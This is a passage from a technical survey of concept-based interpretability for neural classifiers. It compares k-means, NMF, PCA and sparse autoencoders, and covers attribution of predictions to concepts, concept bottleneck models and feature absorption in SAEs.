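| EfficientNetV2 | NMF | 0.63 | 0.68 | 0.17 | 0.38 | 1.98 |
| EfficientNetV2 | PCA | 0.60 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.47 | 2.44 |
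| ResNet50 | k-means | 0.66 | 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50 | NMF | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 0.21 | 0.29 |
| ResNet50 | PCA | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.36 |
| MobileNetV2 | k-means | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.04 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | NMF | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.15 |
| MobileNetV2 | PCA | 0.73 | 0.00 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The order of the errors follows from the constraints. NMF needs non-negative activations, and their averages are also non-negative, so every k-means solution satisfies the NMF constraints. The best NMF solution therefore can't have a larger error than the best k-means solution. By the Eckart–Young–Mirsky theorem, PCA has the smallest error that any sum of k concepts can reach, so NMF can't have a smaller one.

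On all three networks in the experiment, forbidding subtraction (NMF) raises the error only 0.02 or 0.03 above PCA's, while allowing only one concept per input (k-means) raises it by 0.11 or 0.12. If the error is a ratio of lengths, as its name in the paper ("relative ℓ2") suggests, then on ResNet50 k-means leaves about 44% of the squared length of the activations unexplained, compared with 32% for NMF and 29% for PCA.

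The paper's text and table are inconsistent about sparsity. The text defines sparsity as the proportion of non-zero coefficients, which is 1/k for k-means. The table lists a sparsity of 0.95 for k-means and 0.00 for PCA, and marks higher values as better, so its numbers must be the proportion of zeros. *Sparks of Explainability* reprints both with the same mismatch.

If 0.95 is the share of coefficients that are zero, the dictionaries have about 20 concepts each, because k-means uses one per image. On that reading, NMF uses about 11 of the 20 on ResNet50, 7 on MobileNetV2 and 6 on EfficientNetV2. Some of those coefficients may be tiny, but an NMF code on these networks usually combines several concepts.

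Fel and colleagues expected k-means to do well on the outlier score and badly on the distribution distance. K-means reconstructs each activation as an average of real ones, so the reconstructions should stay close to real activations, but they take only a few distinct values. The results only partly match these expectations. K-means has the best outlier score on EfficientNetV2 but ties with NMF on the other two networks, and on ResNet50 the two methods also tie on distribution distance.

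They concluded that NMF had the best balance and used it for the rest of the paper. That seems reasonable for photos that contain several things, but none of the five measures tests whether the concepts in a code are in the photo.

### How far to trust the stability scores

With 1,000 images and about 20 groups, each k-means concept is the average of about 50 activations. Such averages change little from one subset to the next, so k-means should be stable. PCA should be unstable because two directions with nearly equal variance can easily rotate into each other. A principal component and its opposite are also equally valid, so a comparison that treats them as different will overstate PCA's instability.

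But the instability measure probably makes k-means look more stable than it is. It is based on cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors pointing the same way and 0 for two at right angles. (Lower values are better in the table, so instability is presumably one minus the similarity.) Brzozowski and Chung (2026) pointed out in *Ablating Archetypes* that cosine similarity is misleading when all the activations lie far from zero in roughly the same direction. Every k-means centroid then contains the same large average activation, so any two centroids look similar.

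The average similarity between different centroids was 0.30 for DINOv2 and 0.36 for Pythia-160m, a small language model. Subtracting the mean activation reduced both to about zero.

Suppose, for example, that each centroid is the sum of a shared mean m and its own part d, where the d's are at right angles to m and to each other, and m is three times as long as each d. Two different centroids then have a similarity of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.9, so two runs of k-means could find completely unrelated groups and still have an instability of 0.10, close to the 0.08 in the table for ResNet50.

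Nobody has published the corresponding correction for the 2023 networks. The shared part could be large there, because each dictionary covers a single class and uses the last layer before classification, where images of one class tend to cluster together. NMF concepts also benefit somewhat, since vectors without negative entries can't have a negative similarity. PCA concepts don't, because they are at right angles to each other. K-means may well be the most stable of the three methods, but the gap between 0.08 and 0.38 doesn't reliably measure how much more stable it is.

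Later results also suggest that stability doesn't come from hard codes as such. *Archetypal SAE* (Fel, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs on DINOv2 with two relatives of NMF that accept negative activations. Semi-NMF lets the concepts, but not the codes, have negative entries, and convex NMF builds each concept as a weighted average of real activations. Both allow many concepts per input, yet their similarity between runs was about 0.93, compared with 0.54 for a TopK SAE, which keeps only the K largest coefficients. However, the SAE's reconstructions explained 90% of the variance, compared with 67% for semi-NMF and 55% for convex NMF.

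### A test with known contents

An experiment in the same 2025 paper comes closer to testing whether a code lists what is in the picture. Fel and colleagues made twelve sets of 2,000 images, each image a collage of four different objects, such as four kinds of gem. Each set used between 9 and 20 objects in total, and each dictionary had as many concepts as there were objects in the set. For each object, they chose the concept and threshold that best predicted whether the object was in an image, and recorded the accuracy.

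| Method | DINOv2 | ViT (another vision model) |
|---|---|---|
| Convex NMF | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| k-means | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| TopK SAE | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Semi-NMF | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Archetypal SAE | 0.95 | 0.96 |

These accuracies may be only slightly better than those of a method that detects nothing. If all objects are equally common, each of 20 objects is missing from 80% of the collages, so a threshold that never fires is right 80% of the time. With 9 objects, it is right 56% of the time.

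K-means could hardly do much better, because a collage can contain several objects but belongs to only one group. With 20 objects, each one appears in a fifth of the collages, but an average k-means group contains only a twentieth of them. Even if every collage in such a group had a ruby, the group would leave out most of the collages with rubies.

A soft code removes this obstacle but doesn't guarantee that the concepts match the objects. Convex NMF allows several concepts per image and still scores no better than k-means. The archetypal SAE, which keeps each concept close to a weighted average of real activations, does far better than an ordinary TopK SAE, although both let an image contain the same number of concepts. The difference between those two comes from the dictionary. (Brzozowski and Chung traced the repeatability reported for archetypal SAEs to runs that started from the same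 dictionary, but they did not dispute the collage results.)

### What turns NMF into k-means

Requiring the columns of U to be orthogonal makes NMF codes hard, because non-negative columns can be orthogonal only if no input has a positive coefficient on both concepts. Pompili, Gillis and colleagues (2012), in *Two Algorithms for Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization with Application to Clustering*, showed that k-means also requires all inputs in a group to have the same coefficient. Orthogonal NMF lets each input have its own coefficient. It assigns an input to the concept with the most similar direction and uses the coefficient to express how strongly the concept is present. Pompili and colleagues proved that this is equivalent to a version of spherical k-means that clusters activations by angle and gives longer ones more weight.

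Orthogonal NMF and k-means can group the same four activations differently. Suppose "dog" points along the first axis and "grass" along the second, with one faint and one strong example of each: (1, 0), (10, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 10). Orthogonal NMF with two concepts groups the two dogs together and the two grasses together, gives the examples within each pair coefficients in the ratio of 1 to 10, and reconstructs all four exactly. In k-means, that grouping has a squared error of 81. Leaving the strong dog on its own and grouping the faint dog with both grasses lowers the error to about 61, so the best k-means solution gives a faint dog the same label as grass.

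Pompili and colleagues tested this on artificial data with 450 points in six groups. Each point was a randomly shortened copy of its group's centre, with added noise. Orthogonal NMF recovered the groups more accurately than k-means or spherical k-means. Pompili and colleagues recommend it for documents, where the vectors for a long and a short text on the same topic differ mainly in length.

K-means thus imposes two restrictions, one concept per input and one strength per concept, and the ImageNet comparison can't separate their effects. Some of the extra error of k-means may come from ignoring strength. Running orthogonal NMF on the same activations would show how much, since it also allows only one concept per input but lets the concept's strength vary.

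For NMF to become k-means, the orthogonality constraint has to apply to the codes U. Fel and colleagues remark in passing that NMF becomes k-means if the dictionary V is orthogonal, but this is the wrong matrix. When V is non-negative and orthogonal, no two concepts share a neuron. This sorts the neurons into groups, but an input can still contain any combination of concepts. For example, "dog" = (1, 0) and "grass" = (0, 1) are orthogonal, and the activation (0.6, 0.5) contains both. *Spatially Coherent Clustering Based on Orthogonal Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (2021), which uses the same letters, puts the constraint on U.

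### How a TopK SAE divides up activations

An SAE encoder gives each latent a score, wᵢ·x + bᵢ, where x is the activation, wᵢ is the encoder vector of latent i and bᵢ is its bias. A TopK SAE keeps the K largest scores as the code and sets the others to zero. Makhzani and Frey (2014) proposed this rule in *k-Sparse Autoencoders* and tried it on images of handwritten digits.

They noticed a resemblance to k-means when K was small. Early in training, individual latents became tied to groups of images, and the rest were never used. To prevent this, they started with K = 100 and gradually lowered it to 15. They also found that a lower K made latents cover longer strokes, as one would expect if fewer concepts have to account for the whole digit.

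Budd, Ideami and colleagues (2025) worked out the exact relationship between SAEs and k-means in *SplInterp*. They treat an SAE as a spline, a function assembled from simple pieces. The SAE divides the space of activations into regions, one for each set of K latents that can be active together. Within a region, the same K latents always have the highest scores, and the code is just those K scores, so the reconstruction is a linear function of the activation plus a constant. This linear function differs from region to region.

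The regions form a power diagram. In an ordinary power diagram, each centre μᵢ has a weight αᵢ, and a point x belongs to the centre with the smallest adjusted distance ‖x − μᵢ‖² − αᵢ. If all the weights are equal, each point belongs to its nearest centre, as in k-means. Increasing a centre's weight enlarges its region. In a power diagram of order K, two points are in the same region if they have the same K closest centres by adjusted distance.

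To see why a TopK SAE produces such a diagram, use the encoder vectors as centres, μᵢ = wᵢ, and set the weights to αᵢ = 2bᵢ + ‖wᵢ‖². Expanding the square gives

‖x − wᵢ‖² − αᵢ = ‖x‖² − 2(wᵢ·x + bᵢ)

The term ‖x‖² is the same for every latent, so the latents with the smallest adjusted distances have the highest scores. Budd and colleagues also prove the converse, that every order-K power diagram is the set of regions of some TopK SAE.

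K-means is the special case in which every activation in a region gets the same code, with a single 1 in that region's entry, and the dictionary contains one vector per region. The SAE's reconstruction error is then the quantity that k-means minimizes.

An SAE with K = 1 relaxes this by letting the coefficient vary within the region. Like orthogonal NMF, it allows one concept per input at any strength. With a larger K, regions can also share concepts, and many more regions are possible. A k-means dictionary of 32,000 concepts has 32,000 regions, but if eight of those concepts can be active at once, there are about 3 × 10³¹ possible sets, although most of them may never occur.

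### Three latents in the plane

Suppose each activation has two numbers and the SAE has three latents: "dog" = (1, 0), "grass" = (0, 1) and "car" = (−0.71, −0.71). These vectors have length one, the biases are zero, and the encoder and decoder use the same vectors. The region of an activation then depends only on its direction, which the table gives as an angle measured anticlockwise from "dog".

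| K | Active latents | Directions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | dog | −67.5° to 45° |
| 1 | grass | 45° to 157.5° |
| 1 | car | 157.5° to 292.5° |
| 2 | dog and grass | −22.5° to 112.5° |
| 2 | grass and car | 112.5° to 225° |
| 2 | car and dog | 225° to 337.5° |

For K = 1, three boundaries run outwards from the origin, each halfway between two latents. For K = 2, the boundaries lie on the same three lines but on the opposite side of the origin, because what matters now is which latent comes last. (Many SAEs also set negative scores to zero, which would divide these regions further.)

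The activation (0.6, 0.5) scores 0.6 on "dog", 0.5 on "grass" and about −0.78 on "car". The next table compares the two SAEs with a k-means code whose centres are the three vectors.

| Method | Code | Reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| k-means | dog | (1, 0) | 0.41 |
| TopK, K = 1 | dog 0.6 | (0.6, 0) | 0.25 |
| TopK, K = 2 | dog 0.6, grass 0.5 | (0.6, 0.5) | 0 |

If the activation moves to (0.5, 0.6), it crosses a region boundary for K = 1, and the reconstruction jumps from (0.6, 0) to (0, 0.6). For K = 2, the activation stays in the same region, and the reconstruction moves with it.

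A TopK SAE with a larger K still has boundaries where its reconstruction can jump. At a boundary, two latents are tied for K-th place and one replaces the other, so the size of the jump depends on the K-th largest coefficient. This is the largest coefficient when K = 1, but the smallest of the 32 that the SAE keeps when K = 32.

Raising the bias of "grass" to 0.2 raises its weight in the power diagram from 1 to 1.4 and moves its boundary with "dog" towards "dog". The activation (0.6, 0.5) now scores 0.7 on "grass", so for K = 1 its assignment changes from "dog" to "grass", although neither the activation nor the direction of any latent has changed.

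### More accurate regions with less comparable codes

Budd and colleagues also concluded that the most accurate scheme of this piecewise kind, if each region can use whatever vectors suit it best, is clustering plus local PCA. For any given set of regions, the best reconstruction starts from the average activation in the region and adds the principal components of the activations within it. If each non-zero coefficient carries a fixed penalty, the scheme keeps a component only when the variance along it exceeds the penalty, so some regions may need ten components and others none.

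The codes of such a scheme are hard to compare across regions. The first coefficient might stand for fur length in a region of dog photos and viewing angle in a region of car photos, so a value of 0.8 can't be interpreted without knowing the region. An analyst couldn't count the photos that contain concept 1 or compare its strength in a dog photo and a car photo.

In an SAE, by contrast, the "grass" latent adds the same vector whether the other active latent is "dog" or "car". Budd and colleagues describe this as giving up some accuracy for interpretability. Sharing a vector makes such comparisons possible but doesn't ensure that people would recognize the same concept in both regions.

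A small experiment agrees with the theory, but it is weak evidence about how the methods compare in practice. Budd and colleagues placed 100 points in the plane in three clusters: a horizontal line, a square and a diagonal line. TopK SAEs had less error than k-means with three centres, but more than k-means with one principal component added to each of the same three clusters. However, the SAEs had 80 latents, and k-means with 80 centres for 100 points would have had very little error. In addition, two of the three clusters were lines, which one principal component fits almost perfectly.

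The theorem also doesn't account for the memory and data needed to give every region its own vectors. An SAE with 32,000 latents needs 32,000 dictionary vectors, however many regions it has. Local PCA needs a new set for each region, and with anything like 10³¹ regions, there wouldn't be enough memory to store the vectors or enough data to learn them. Practical versions, such as mixtures of factor analyzers, use far fewer regions.

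## Crediting a classifier's prediction to concepts

A dictionary describes what an activation contains, which may differ from what the network uses. The activation for a photo of a St Bernard can contain a lot of "grass" even if the classifier would recognize the dog just as well without it. To learn which concepts affected a prediction, researchers have to trace their effects from the code to the output.

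### Contributions in a linear final layer

The last step of many classifiers is linear. The network multiplies each number in the activation a by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant b, which gives a score for one class:

y = w·a + b

The dictionary rebuilds the activation with some error r, so a = u₁v₁ + … + u_kv_k + r. Substituting this into the score gives

y = u₁(w·v₁) + … + u_k(w·v_k) + w·r + b

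Concept i therefore contributes uᵢ(w·vᵢ), the amount of the concept times the effect of one unit of it on the class score. The term w·r is the part of the score that the dictionary doesn't reconstruct. It depends on how far the error r extends along w, so a short error can matter a lot if it points along w, while an error perpendicular to w has no effect, however long it is.

Unlike coefficients, contributions don't depend on how long the concept vectors are.

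Suppose a photo has the code (0.6, 0.5) on "dog" and "grass", and we want to explain its score for the class "sheepdog". One unit of "dog" adds 1 to this score and one unit of "grass" adds 4, perhaps because most sheepdogs in the training photos stood in fields. For simplicity, let r and b be zero.

| Concept | Coefficient | Effect of one unit | Contribution | Share of score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
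| dog | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6 | 23% |
| grass | 0.5 | 4 | 2.0 | 77% |

"Dog" has the larger coefficient, but "grass" contributes most of the score. An analyst who labelled the photo "dog" would miss that the classifier relies mainly on the background.

What a hard code reports depends on how it became hard:

| Code | Credited to "dog" | Credited to "grass" | Left in w·r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft code | 0.6 | 2.0 | 0 |
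| Largest coefficient only | 0.6 | 0 | 2.0 |
| k-means, centre at v₁ | 1.0 | 0 | 1.6 |
| k-means, centre at 0.6v₁ + 0.5v₂ | 2.6 | 0 | 0 |

In the middle two rows, the missing part of the score at least appears in the error term. The last row is more misleading because nothing seems to be missing. For example, the centre of a group of dogs photographed on grass contains both dog and grass, but if the analyst names the group "dog", the whole score goes to "dog".

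Because each centre is the average of its group, the errors within a group average to zero, and so does w·r. K-means can therefore explain why one group scores higher than another on average. Any difference in score between two photos in the same group goes into the error term.

### Importance measures

If there are more layers after the dictionary, the score is some function g of the rebuilt activation, and there may be no fixed weight to multiply by. In their 2023 comparison of extraction methods, Fel and colleagues point out that the usual measures of concept importance are attribution methods, which researchers normally apply to pixels, applied to the code instead. Four of them are:

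- **TCAV** (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), which ACE and ICE use, is based on the gradient: how fast the score rises as one adds a little of the concept.
- **Occlusion** sets one coefficient to zero and records how far the score drops.
- **Integrated gradients** averages the gradient along a straight path from an empty code to the actual one, then multiplies it by the coefficient.
- **Sobol indices**, which CRAFT uses, multiply every coefficient by a random number between 0 and 1, many times over. A concept's index is the share of the variance in the score that would remain, on average, if all the other coefficients were fixed.

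With a linear final layer, we can work out what each measure gives for the sheepdog photo.

| Measure | Formula, with cᵢ = uᵢ(w·vᵢ) | dog | grass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient (TCAV) | w·vᵢ | 1 | 4 |
| Occlusion | cᵢ | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Integrated gradients | cᵢ | 0.6 | 2.0 |
| Sobol index | cᵢ² / Σc² | 0.08 | 0.92 |

(Fel and colleagues' formula for integrated gradients has an extra factor of one half, which looks like a slip and doesn't affect rankings.)

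The gradient doesn't depend on how much of the concept is present. If the photo had only 0.05 of "grass", "grass" would contribute 0.2 and "dog" 0.6, but the gradients would still be 4 and 1. Sobol indices do depend on the amount, but squaring the contributions overstates the largest one's share and removes the signs, so a concept that lowers the score by 2 gets the same index as one that raises it by 2.

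### Why contributions stop adding up

Suppose a later layer subtracts 2 from the sheepdog score and replaces negative results with zero. The score is now 0.6. Removing either "dog" or "grass" reduces it to zero, so occlusion gives each concept an importance of 0.6, and the two importances add up to twice the score. If the later layer instead caps the score at 0.5, either concept alone is enough to reach the cap, so occlusion gives both an importance of zero.

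| Later layer | Score | Occlusion (dog, grass) | Integrated gradients (dog, grass) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.6 | 0.6, 2.0 | 0.6, 2.0 |
| Subtract 2, replace negatives with zero | 0.6 | 0.6, 0.6 | 0.14, 0.46 |
| Cap at 0.5 | 0.5 | 0, 0 | 0.12, 0.38 |

Integrated gradients always add up to the difference between the actual score and the score at the start of the path, but how that difference is divided among the concepts can depend on the starting point. An empty code is one reasonable choice. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) instead measures contributions from an artificial activation at which the network is highly uncertain. A concept then gets credit only for the amount by which it exceeds that baseline, leaving a residual that no concept explains.

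Another option is to change the network. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) uses image classifiers made of B-cos layers, each of which multiplies its input by a matrix that depends on that input. For any one input, a stack of these layers also amounts to a single matrix, so the contributions add up to the score even if the concepts come from an early layer. *FaCT* also places a sparse autoencoder inside the network and passes on only its reconstruction, which removes the w·r term. This lowered ImageNet accuracy by less than 3%.

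They used the contributions to study a basketball photo that the network had classified as volleyball. Concepts such as "ball", "jersey" and "limbs" contributed to both classes, while one concept contributed only to volleyball and another only to basketball. Looking only at the dominant concept couldn't have shown which evidence the two classes shared.

Even in this design, removing a concept that contributes 0.6 may not lower the score by 0.6, because the removal changes the input to the later layers, and therefore the matrix. Researchers have to test whether the contributions predict the effect of removing concepts.

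### Testing importance by removing concepts

Fel and colleagues adapted three such tests from work on pixels. Deletion sets coefficients to zero one at a time, starting with the most important concept, and tracks the score, which falls quickly if the ranking is faithful. Insertion starts from an empty code and adds concepts back, so a faithful ranking makes the score rise quickly. μFidelity removes random sets of concepts and calculates the correlation between the drop in the score and the total importance of the removed concepts.

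In the sheepdog example, deleting concepts in order of contribution lowers the score from 2.6 to 0.6 and then to 0. Deleting them in order of coefficient lowers it from 2.6 to 2.0 and then to 0, so the largest-coefficient rule fails the deletion test here.

Fel and colleagues ran the tests at four depths of ResNet50, averaging over ten ImageNet classes. On all three tests, importance estimates tended to be more faithful in later layers. They also proved that when the concepts come from the penultimate layer, four methods get the best possible result on every test: occlusion, integrated gradients, gradient × input (which multiplies the gradient by the coefficient) and RISE (which averages the score over random masks that keep the concept). The plain gradient has no such guarantee. The four methods all rank concepts by uᵢ(w·vᵢ), and removing a set of concepts lowers the score by exactly the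 sum of their contributions.

These guarantees apply to the score of the reconstruction, g(uVᵀ), and don't involve the error r. A k-means code has only one active concept, so occlusion would rank that concept perfectly even if the effect of "grass" were attributed to "dog". Detecting what a code leaves out also requires comparing the score of the reconstruction with that of the original activation.

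Setting coefficients to zero can also produce activations that the network never encounters in practice. In earlier layers, part of a drop may occur because the activation is unusual, not because the concept is missing.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues tested their contribution scores by deleting concepts in order of contribution. This reduced both the top score and the overall accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by gradients or Sobol indices, especially in earlier layers. At one early layer, accuracy collapsed after just a few deletions. The deleted concepts belonged to a small set that contributes to every decision. When the researchers exempted this set, their ranking still did better than the others.

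### Strategic cluster graphs

Researchers can also use importance scores for single images to study whether a network recognizes all members of a class in the same way. Fel and colleagues used NMF on the penultimate layer to extract concepts, and integrated gradients to compute the importance of every concept for each image of a class. They then plotted the images in two dimensions with UMAP, so that images with similar patterns of importance tend to appear near each other. They call the result a strategic cluster graph.

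In the graph for "espresso", the concepts included foam, latte art, transparent cups, cup handles and the coffee. Two photos that look different can still be close together if the same concepts drove their scores.

The position of an image reflects the importance of all the concepts, but its colour shows only the most important one. Fel and colleagues also used this single label to calculate a concept's prevalence, which is how often it is the most important one, and its reliability, which is the classifier's accuracy on those images. For "lemon", peel texture was the most important concept in 90% of images. When the most important concept was a pile of round, yellow objects, the classifier was right only 40% of the time.

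This use of the largest entry is better than the largest-coefficient rule because it compares effects on the score, and it would label the sheepdog photo "grass". But it still doesn't show how close the other concepts came. Suppose peel supplies 55% of the score and wedge shape 45% in 90 of 100 lemon photos, while peel supplies 10% and wedge shape 90% in the other ten. Peel then has a prevalence of 90% and wedge shape 10%, but their average shares of the score are 50.5% and 49.5%. Reporting average shares next to prevalence would show that the two concepts contribute almost equally.

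Reliability has a similar problem. The 40% accuracy could mean that piles of yellow objects mislead the classifier, or that those images show too little peel. Comparing photos with the same amount of "pile" and different amounts of "peel" would help separate these explanations, but the single label doesn't record the amounts.

The labels were still useful for sorting errors. An orange that the network had classified as a lemon was labeled "peel texture", and a cathedral roof was labeled "wedge shape".

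### Using fewer concepts per image

An explanation that lists thousands of concepts is too long to read, though one with a single concept may leave out too much. A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that computes scores for a set of concepts and predicts the class from those scores alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models Without Predefined Concepts* (Schrodi, Schur and colleagues, 2024) presents one called UCBM that limits how many concepts it uses for each image.

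UCBM first uses non-negative matrix factorization (NMF) to learn concepts from the activations of an existing classifier. For a new image, it computes the cosine similarity between the activation and each concept, and normalizes it. A gate then subtracts a learned offset for each concept and replaces negative results with zero. A linear layer turns the remaining values into class scores. Training penalizes large gate outputs, which pushes most of them to zero, and the number of nonzero outputs can vary from image to image.

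Schrodi and colleagues also penalized the weights of the linear layer and noticed that this made the classifier rely too much on a single concept. To spread the predictions over more concepts, they used dropout, which switches off random concepts during training.

UCBM was tested on ImageNet, CUB (bird species) and Places365 (scenes). The table gives its accuracy on each, with the average number of concepts per image in brackets.

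| Dataset | Original classifier | UCBM | UCBM without gate and dropout |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 80.9% | 79.0% (21 of 3,000) | 79.6% (all 3,000) |
| CUB | 76.7% | 74.6% (81 of 200) | 74.6% (all 200) |
| Places365 | 53.7% | 50.9% (51 of 1,825) | 51.9% (all 1,825) |

On ImageNet, going from 3,000 concepts to 21 lowers accuracy by about half a point, less than the 1.3 points lost by switching to concepts. Weakening the penalty and the dropout closes the gap between the two versions of UCBM. Schrodi and colleagues didn't test a version with one concept per image, and the 81 concepts for birds suggest that some tasks need many more than others.

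The newer method in *AnyBottle* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) adapts the number of concepts to the difficulty of the image, adding them in a fixed order until the classifier is confident enough. In the paper's examples, the classifier needed two concepts to pass 90% confidence on a photo of a gorilla and three on a boxer dog, but 14 to reach 95% on a difficult photo of an ice bear. Because the order is fixed, fewer concepts might have been enough. With on/off scores instead of graded ones, the method needed more concepts on every dataset, though on/off scores can reduce leakage, in which concept scores carry unintended information.

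Both methods train a new classifier on top of the concepts. The contributions they assign to concepts explain that classifier's predictions, and the original network may use the same concepts differently.

### A ray that UCBM misclassified

An example from Schrodi and colleagues shows how far coefficients and contributions can differ in a trained model. UCBM classified a photo of an electric ray as a stingray, with scores of 1.65 and 1.97. These are the three concepts with the largest effects on the two classes:

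| Concept | Similarity | Contribution to "stingray" | Contribution to "electric ray" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue or green dots | 5.87 | 1.77 | 0.59 |
| Blue dotted ray skin | 2.45 | 1.67 | 0.89 |
| Dotted ray skin | 1.30 | −0.93 | 0.62 |

(Schrodi and colleagues define contributions using the similarity before the gate subtracts its offset, so they may not add up exactly to the scores.)

"Blue or green dots" has by far the largest similarity. It is also the largest contributor to "stingray", but only the third largest to "electric ray". The most important concept depends on the class, so a single concept label for the photo can't be right for both classes.

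A concept's importance also depends on which classes are compared. "Dotted ray skin" favours "electric ray" over "stingray", the class that UCBM chose, by 1.56, while the dots favour "stingray" by 1.18. "Dotted ray skin" matters most for the choice between the two rays, although its similarity is only about a fifth of the dots'.

Negative contributions also make percentages hard to interpret. The dots and the blue dotted skin supply 90% and 85% of the "stingray" score, and keeping only those two concepts would raise the score to 3.44. *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes the same effect for a linear classifier on SAE reconstructions, where a subset of concepts can give a class a higher score than the full set.

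### Do the explanations help a reader?

A faithful explanation can still be useless to its reader. One way to test usefulness is simulatability, which measures how well a reader can predict what the model will do. In *ConSim*, Poché, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) ran such tests on text classifiers, using language models as the readers to compare thousands of settings.

The reader, usually GPT-4o-mini, first received a description of the task and a list of the concepts that mattered for each class, with the words that activated each concept most. In some settings, it also saw 20 example texts with the classifier's predictions, with or without the importance of the concepts in each text. It then predicted the classifier's output on 20 new texts that came with no explanation. The classifier had got half of these texts wrong, so solving the task correctly was not enough.

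Poché and colleagues measured importance with gradient × input at the penultimate layer, and hid concepts with less than 5% of the total. Over all settings, the methods ranked as follows:

| Rank | Source of the concepts |
|---|---|
| 1 | NMF |
| 2 (tied) | SAE and independent component analysis (ICA) |
| 4 | Single neurons |
| 5 | No explanation |
| 6 | PCA |
| 7 | Singular value decomposition (SVD), a close relative of PCA |

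Explanations from PCA and SVD were thus worse than no explanation. Poché and colleagues suggest that NMF and SAEs do well because their codes are sparse and non-negative. That fits PCA's low ranking, but ICA allows negative coefficients and still ties with the SAE. The researchers also used an older type of SAE and think its results are probably underestimated.

The explanations clearly helped only when the researchers replaced class names such as "surgeon" with labels such as "Class_0". With the real names, GPT-4o-mini seemed to solve the task itself and ignore the concepts. Once the reader had the list of concepts for each class, adding their importance in individual texts made no difference. This is discouraging for attribution for single inputs, but the test measures what a reader learns that applies to new texts. An explanation of one prediction may be more useful for investigating that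 prediction.

ConSim didn't include k-means, so it doesn't directly compare hard and soft codes. There is also no proof that people would rank the methods in the same order.

*Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations* (Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues, 2022) reports a study with 125 participants and a scene classifier. Participants marked the concepts they saw in a photo, and a formula added up the weights of those concepts for each of four classes. The class with the highest total matched the classifier's prediction 64.8% of the time with 8 concepts and 63.6% with 32. Participants who saw only example photos of each class, with no concepts, chose correctly 60.0% of the time. These differences are small compared with the variation between participants.

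Longer lists took more time and led to more mistakes. With 8 concepts, participants spent a median of 17 seconds per photo and recognized 72% of the concepts present. With 32, they spent 46 seconds and recognized 57%. But when participants were told how accuracy improved with length and offered explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 concepts, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32, and only about 12% chose 4.

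## Sparse autoencoder features that fail to fire: the first-letter experiments

A concept can affect a prediction even when the latent named after it has a coefficient of zero, because another latent may carry the same direction. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found a systematic form of this in every SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones. For example, a latent that seems to detect words starting with S does not fire on "short", but a latent for the word "short" does. They call this absorption because the specific latent absorbs the direction of the general one.

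### Four concepts in 50 dimensions

Chanin and colleagues first produced absorption in artificial activations. They represented four concepts as perpendicular unit vectors in a 50-dimensional space, and each activation was the sum of the vectors for the concepts present. Concept 0 occurred in 25% of activations and the other three in 5% each. The SAE had four latents and a penalty on the sum of its coefficients.

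When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE learned one latent for each, and each latent fired exactly when its concept was present. The researchers then changed the data so that concept 1 still occurred in 5% of activations, but only together with concept 0. "Short" and "starts with S" are related in this way, since the word never occurs without the letter. The latent for concept 0 now fired only when concept 1 was absent, and the latent for concept 1 reconstructed both concepts by itself. Concepts 2 and 3 remained independent, and their latents were unaffected.

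The reason is the number of latents needed to rebuild an activation. Let g be the direction of the general concept and s the direction of the specific one. An activation that contains both is g + s. A dictionary with separate vectors for g and s needs two latents to rebuild it, but a dictionary that replaces s with a vector along g + s needs only one.

| Concepts present | Share of activations | Code with separate latents | Code with absorption |
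|---|---|---|---|
| General only | 20% | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| General and specific | 5% | 1, 1 | 0, 1.41 |
| Neither | 75% | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

(The 1.41 is √2, the length of g + s, because dictionary vectors have length one.)

Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation perfectly, but absorption lowers the average number of active latents from 0.30 to 0.25 and the average sum of the coefficients from 0.30 to 0.27. Training therefore favours absorption, even though the general latent then does not fire on a fifth of the activations that contain its concept.

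The encoder can keep the general latent from firing on g + s by using g − s to compute its score. The score is then 1 for g alone and 1 − 1 = 0 for g + s. The latent's dictionary vector is still exactly g, so an analyst who looked only at the dictionary would see nothing wrong.

Chanin and colleagues also prove that any amount of absorption lowers the penalty. If the specific latent takes over a fraction δ of g, the two coefficients are 1 − δ and 1, which sum to 2 − δ. In their proof, the specific latent's vector grows longer as δ increases, which overstates the reduction. With vectors of length one, the sum is (1 − δ) + √(1 + δ²), which still falls steadily, from 2 without absorption to 1.41 with full absorption.

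### When absorption is only partial

Full absorption fixes the ratio of the two concepts, because one coefficient has to represent both. Chanin and colleagues therefore let the strength of the general concept vary a little. The general latent then fired weakly to correct the total:

| Strength of general concept | Strength of specific concept | General latent | Specific latent |
|---|---|---|---|
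| 1.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.27 |
| 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.12 | 1.27 |
| 0.75 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.26 |

These numbers fit a δ of 0.78. The specific latent supplies 0.78 of the general concept, and the general latent adds any remainder. At a strength of 0.75 there is no remainder, so the general latent does not fire.

Absorption can also occur when the concepts aren't perfectly nested. When the specific concept occurred without the general one 5% of the time, its latent absorbed only about a third of g. Full absorption would have increased the reconstruction error whenever s occurred alone, because a latent with direction g + s would also add g, and no other latent could subtract it.

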